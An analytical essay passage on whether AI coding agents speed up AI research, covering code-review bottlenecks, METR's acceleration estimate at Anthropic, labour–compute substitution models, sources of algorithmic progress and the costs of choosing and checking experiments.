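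### Where the extra code goes

More code helps only if somebody can check it and use it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this at 718 companies, using 300 million records of code changes, task lists and calendar events. The companies adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use a difference-in-differences design, as Rock did in his study of TensorFlow.

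They found that programmers wrote more code, but that not all of the gain reached the finished software. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives the main figures for the period after companies introduced agents:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Requests to merge code | +23% |
| Comments by reviewers, per request | +35% |
| Time from request to merge | +49% |
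| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Completed tasks and product features | No statistically significant change |

Reviewers, who check a change before the company accepts it, had more requests to review and wrote more comments on each, for a total of about 1.23 × 1.35 = 1.66 times as many comments. The share of requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some AI for reviewing, but people still wrote more than three-quarters of the comments.

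This is strong evidence of a new bottleneck at ordinary software companies, because the sample is large and the measures don't depend on opinion. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where a researcher may run an experimental program once and throw it away, so nobody else needs to review it. She still has to find out whether a surprising result comes from her idea or from a bug, which is harder if she didn't write the code. The lack of a statistically significant change in completed tasks also doesn't rule out a modest increase.

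A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, similarly found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Additional software that hardly anyone downloads is probably worth much less than the growth in code suggests, though some of it may have been useful to the people who made it.

The most direct test of research output came from Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers under submission to the NeurIPS conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for graphics processors. The papers' original authors, who had thought about the questions for months, collaborated on the test and judged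 the agent's work.

The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. The study covers only two papers, so it can't show how often agents fail, and the authors may have judged the work strictly because it competed with their own. But the study does show that an agent can do all the programming without producing research that experts accept.

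The agent might still help those same experts. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, an online essay, argues that laboratories can gain a lot by getting from idea to result faster while people keep choosing the ideas. An agent could write the experiment, fix small problems while it runs, look for bugs and warn the researcher when a measurement seems wrong. Companies can train models for these jobs because success is fairly easy to recognise, whereas it may take months to learn whether a research idea was good.

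If this is right, tests of whole research projects understate how much agents help. But the essay doesn't measure the gain, which depends on how much of the loop was programming.

### Has AI progress itself sped up?

If coding agents have greatly sped up research, model capabilities should be improving faster than before, but the Epoch Capabilities Index shows no sign of such an acceleration. In data up to December 2025, the best public score was rising by about 15 points a year. In data up to September 2026, the trend since September 2024 was about 14 points a year.

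METR, however, concluded in a report of 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased models' results, data on training and computing, and interviews with staff. According to Infobae, METR thinks the true factor could be between 1.3 and 3. On the index that Anthropic uses, progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

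METR is confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the additional unit; if it has gone only to 1.3, AI would account for 0.24 of the additional 0.3. Staff told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, and that fully autonomous work contributed less.

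The finding surprised people who had studied the question. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer thezvi says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic's own estimates were also lower than METR's, at 1.5 or more in September in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 later in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

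Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

The measured speedup also depends on the starting period. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year in that period and rises by 20 a year now. The pace has doubled, but if the normal pace was 13 points a year, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast as normal.

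Doubling the pace of overall progress would also require a much larger change in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year while training compute grew four- to fivefold. If compute grew 4.5-fold, the two together were equivalent to a 3 × 4.5 = 13.5-fold increase in compute each year. If each such increase raises capabilities by the same number of points, doubling the pace would take 13.5 × 13.5 = 182-fold growth a year. With compute still growing 4.5-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 182/4.5, or about 40-fold, each year, which is nearly three and a half years of algorithmic progress at the old rate.

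These estimates describe the whole industry, and Anthropic may differ. Still, 40-fold growth is so fast that part of the measured acceleration may come from the index itself. METR notes that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Training a model on many similar problems can raise its scores on such tasks without improving it as much at work that is harder to grade.

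It is also unclear how much of AI's contribution was engineering. An agent that programs an experiment saves researchers labour. But a model can also write training problems for the next model or grade millions of answers, which no team of people could do at that scale. If such work produced much of the acceleration, the result is weak evidence about whether programming had been slowing research.

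The steady public index doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because better research takes time to reach the public. Researchers have to finish their experiments, use the results in a new model, then train and test it before release. According to thezvi, the case that progress hasn't sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos, holds only if METR's data on internal models are excluded. If the acceleration is real and the best internal models are eventually released, the public index should begin to rise faster too.

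The index could also miss a small acceleration. At 15 points a year, scores rise 7.5 points in six months. If research went 20% faster, they would rise nine points, only 1.5 more. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so the timing of a single release could hide such an effect or look like one. Better tests may be hard to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

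Another reply is that ideas become harder to find. In many industries, companies have needed more and more researchers just to keep progress steady. AI laboratories have also been adding people and chips quickly, with staff growing two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Coding agents could therefore have helped a great deal while the trend stayed flat, because progress would otherwise have slowed. But this reply could explain away almost any flat trend, so it needs separate evidence that progress would have slowed without the agents, such as evidence that each improvement has been taking more work.

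The acceleration at Anthropic might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run more efficiently, and less with new architectures. Some of the easier improvements, such as faster kernels, can yield only limited gains. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it has no confidence in that conclusion.

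## What would limit research if engineering cost nothing?

If a laboratory's AI agents could write and debug any program at no cost, its researchers would still need chips to test their ideas and data to train on. Someone would also have to choose the experiments and decide whether to believe the results. The speedup would depend on how much extra programming could make up for shortages of these other inputs.

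### Can labour replace compute?

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input can replace another. Let L be research labour, including the work of AI agents, and let E be experimental compute. The standard formula for research output Y is

Y = [ a × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × E^((σ − 1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity and a is the weight of labour. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × E^(1 − a). When σ is 0, output depends only on whichever input is scarcer.

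Suppose labour has a weight of one third, and L, E and Y all start at 1. The laboratory then gets ten times as much labour and no more compute. If σ is 2, the inner exponent is 1/2 and output becomes

[ 1/3 × √10 + 2/3 × 1 ]² = 2.96

| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 4.64 | No ceiling |
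| 2 | 2.96 | 16 | No ceiling |

When the elasticity is below 1, output has a limit however much labour is added. At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives the same numbers as Amdahl's law with p equal to one third.

One third is a reasonable guess for the weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a company spends its money well and an input makes up a third of that spending, 1% more of the input raises output by a third of a percent.

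### Two estimates from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. If researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5 it will use 1.4 times as much, and with an elasticity of 0 it won't change the mix.

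Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and wages from company accounts, job adverts and salary websites. They took the price of compute from rental rates for graphics processors. The companies don't publish their experimental compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

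Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. With a labour weight of one third, ten times as much labour would multiply output by about 3.2.

But a researcher may need larger experiments as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu's other model therefore measures research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which depends on its experimental compute divided by its training compute. If an hour of computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. In this model, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but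 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which ten times as much labour would add nothing.

So the disagreement depends on how large an experiment must be to predict what will work in a frontier training run. The near-zero estimate can hold even if experiments are smaller than full-size runs. If tests at a thousandth of the scale are reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute of one full-size run, but each test must still grow as frontier models do. The high estimate fits ideas that researchers can test on the same small model however large the leading models become.

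Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can predict results at larger scales. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at increasingly large scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and further research might improve the extrapolation. If AI agents did that research, their labour would replace compute even in the model with an elasticity near zero.

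Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong because experimental compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so the number of frontier experiments never changes. The high estimate drops to 1.49 in data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so it implies a ceiling on output that the original estimate does not.

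### What the research compute is for

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for users. About $500 million of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models. The other 90% paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The totals come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year.

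Smaller companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs took about 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, whose budget was more than 20 times larger than either of theirs. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending.

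These figures suggest that Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one third was far too low for OpenAI, at least if training compute means the final runs of released models. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect either of their estimates, but an error that changed over time would.

OpenAI also ran many of its experiments because it couldn't tell in advance which ideas would work. With better judgement it could have used less compute, but the spending shares don't show how much less.

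AI agents now use some of the same chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement that reported the 100-fold growth in coding models' share of research compute, also reports that the company's use of agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold over the same six months. It notes that such figures don't measure research progress by themselves. If coding models' share had gone from 0.1% to 10%, other research would have lost about a tenth of its chips, unless the total grew. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so the total probably did grow, although part of that compute serves customers.

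Even if AI agents made engineering free, they would still need chips to run on. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another. If agents learn to do more of the tasks but each task still needs as much compute as before, the same chips have to cover more work. Research can therefore keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips only if agents both do more tasks and get more done per chip. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, output per chip was the tighter of these two limits. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it may be too optimistic about how far a laboratory could go without buying more chips. Its elasticity of 0.61 comes from a model of economic growth, not from data on AI laboratories.

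### Could AI labour keep research accelerating?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up although the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better algorithms) > 1

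The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the return ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The last quantity comes from how Epoch Capabilities Index scores rise with training compute. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute adds about 15 points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so the gain in research effort per point must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

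At exactly that threshold, the loop sustains itself. A 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, 0.065 points make it about 1% more productive, which is enough to produce the next 1% improvement. Above the threshold, each improvement is larger than the one before. Below the threshold, AI can still speed up research a great deal, but growth would eventually slow without more people or compute.

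To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. They assume that AI gave researchers no uplift at that time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported a fourfold uplift. This gives

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold uplift would give only about 4%. The fourfold figure also covers only how fast people work, and research needs chips too. If labour has a weight of one third and the elasticity of substitution is 1, making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or 1.59, which is about 3% per point.

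However, the threshold is just as uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that algorithmic efficiency, including gains from better data, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. With tenfold improvement and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. With twofold improvement, it would rise to 24%.

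The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. Under this calibration, AI labour probably could not yet sustain an acceleration alone, but changing one assumption can reverse that conclusion.

### Where do gains in algorithmic efficiency come from?

Both the return to research and the role of compute depend on what has made training more efficient. If it was hundreds of small tricks, faster programming should help researchers find more. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested many of the known improvements. According to their summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, most of those they tested gave small gains that were the same at every scale. Together these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, which is less than 10% of the total improvement they extrapolated for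 the largest models of 2025.

Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with training compute. The larger was replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one piece at a time, with the transformer. According to Epoch AI's figures from the experiments, a modern transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same error. With 30 times as many operations, it needed 26 times less. A simple extrapolation to 10²³ operations puts the factor above 20,000. The other change was Chinchilla, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, named after the DeepMind model that demonstrated it.

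If this is right, buying chips produced much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas, because larger training runs drew more benefit from the same two changes. Faster programmers without more chips would have gained much less. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 1,000 and T is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T raises capability to 400.

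The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, but the conclusion concerns models trained with 100,000 times more. Laboratories may also have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. A company that couldn't get more chips would have a stronger reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data, and that few truly algorithmic improvements have had a massive effect. His main exception is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which also depends on good sets of problems. He bases the claim largely on experience in the field.

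An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* supports him. It compared changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, with changes in public datasets over about the same period. GPT-2's data came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 researchers could use UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model. The better data accounted for most of the gain, but the article calls it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. One reason for caution is that the filter is itself a trained model, so better models can help produce better data.

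Data from a stronger model can save even more compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT that kept 97% of its capability for about 3% of the training compute. But somebody had to train BERT first, so this kind of saving helps a company that is catching up more than one at the frontier.

If gains in AI depend on scale, more programming doesn't replace chips. If they depend on data, programmers and agents can do much of the work, because it involves filtering text, writing practice problems and building environments where a model can practise. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time boost, while producing practice problems may be easier to sustain and automate.

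Both explanations are probably partly right. Gundlach's experiments measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, so they could easily miss the effect of data that improves its programming or mathematics. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that rise more easily than methods that help only at large scale.

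### Why haven't rich laboratories hired enough engineers?

The leading laboratories can afford many more programmers than they have. If ordinary engineering were the main limit on their research, they should already have hired people until it no longer was. Instead they spend heavily on chips. At an assumed $500,000 per engineer per year and $2 per processor-hour, $50 million pays for either 100 engineers or about 2,850 processors for a year. A company that chooses the processors presumably expects them to contribute more.

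This is a good argument against the idea that leading laboratories just lack people to write code. But their staff has also grown quickly, so they evidently expected more people to help. A well-run company hires until another engineer is worth only what she costs, which still leaves useful work undone. If a job is worth $100,000 to a laboratory but would cost $300,000 in salaries, the laboratory is right to leave it. If an agent could do it for $3,000, it would be worth doing. Cheaper engineering can therefore speed up research even at a company that had already hired as many engineers as it should.

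Some engineering is also hard to buy at any reasonable price. Few people can improve a kernel like FlashAttention-4, and higher pay mostly moves them from one company to another. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered members of his team signing bonuses of $100 million. If he was right, the best people are extremely scarce, but such offers went mainly to researchers, so they are weak evidence about ordinary programmers.

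Larger teams also spend more time coordinating. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, while 100 people form 4,950. Fred Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM, argued in 1975 that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because the people who know the system have to stop and teach newcomers. Managers can reduce the problem by dividing a program into parts that different teams can change separately, but this is difficult for a training run in which the data, model and kernels all affect one another.

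Secrecy is another obstacle. Anyone who learns how a laboratory trains its best model may later take that knowledge to a competitor, so the laboratory has a reason to keep teams small and avoid outside contractors. It is unknown how much research this prevents, because laboratories don't publish which projects they rejected for fear of leaks.

AI agents could relieve some of these shortages. Once a model can write good kernels, a company can run thousands of copies without the risk of losing them to a competitor. But Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work, and the same is true of copies of an agent. If research speeds up a lot when agents provide scarce engineering skills, that would be evidence that laboratories had been unable to hire enough people with those skills. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is consistent with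 this, but it isn't a clean test, because agents there do more than engineering.

### Choosing experiments

More programmers can't necessarily replace one researcher with excellent judgement. Tadepalli objects that standard growth models implausibly imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his own model, having more workers can make up for lower skill only within a task.

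Good judgement also saves compute. If each experiment costs $100,000 and one idea in 20 works, each success costs $2 million. A researcher who picks ideas well enough that one in ten works gets twice as many successes from the same chips. Much of the possible substitution between labour and compute probably comes from choosing better experiments, so better judgement could raise σ even if free programming left it low.

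The best evidence that programming alone isn't enough comes from METR's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that an agent found early improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on the agent and its experiments. Returns to spending on people fell much more slowly. The agent could program as much as it needed to, and the contest has a clear score, so a shortage of engineering probably doesn't explain the stall. But the agent's curve comes from a single run, and a newer model might get further before it stalls.

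Evidence on AI's research judgement is mixed. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude made the better research decision 64% of the time, which suggests that models are catching up with people. In a study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. But when the same group later had people carry out the ideas, scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the researchers', which suggests that an idea's flaws can stay hidden until someone tries it.

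### Checking the results

Checking uses labour, compute and time, and labour is the most likely of these to become cheap. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3% on the company's internal test of debugging research systems, up from 50% for GPT-5.5. But Chan, Winter and colleagues report that even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. A laboratory that relies on agents to write its experiments still needs people for those tasks, and it may not know in advance which ones they are.

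Research would still need compute even if every program were correct. Suppose a model's benchmark score varies by chance from one training run to another, with a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of one point at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 16 runs with the new method and 16 without it. Detecting an improvement of half a point takes about 63 of each. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, so a field that advances through small gains needs a great deal of compute to know which of them are real.

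Researchers can sometimes need fewer experimental runs if they use a test with less random variation or check several changes together. But two changes that each help may not help when combined.

Finally, some results take months to arrive. Chan, Winter and colleagues say a large training run can take three months or more. A company with enough chips can run several at once, but if the design of each run depends on the result of the previous one, five three-month runs take at least 15 months, however quickly the code is ready. Laboratories can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, which lets them learn from shorter experiments. But this doesn't test a new architecture that has to be trained from the start.
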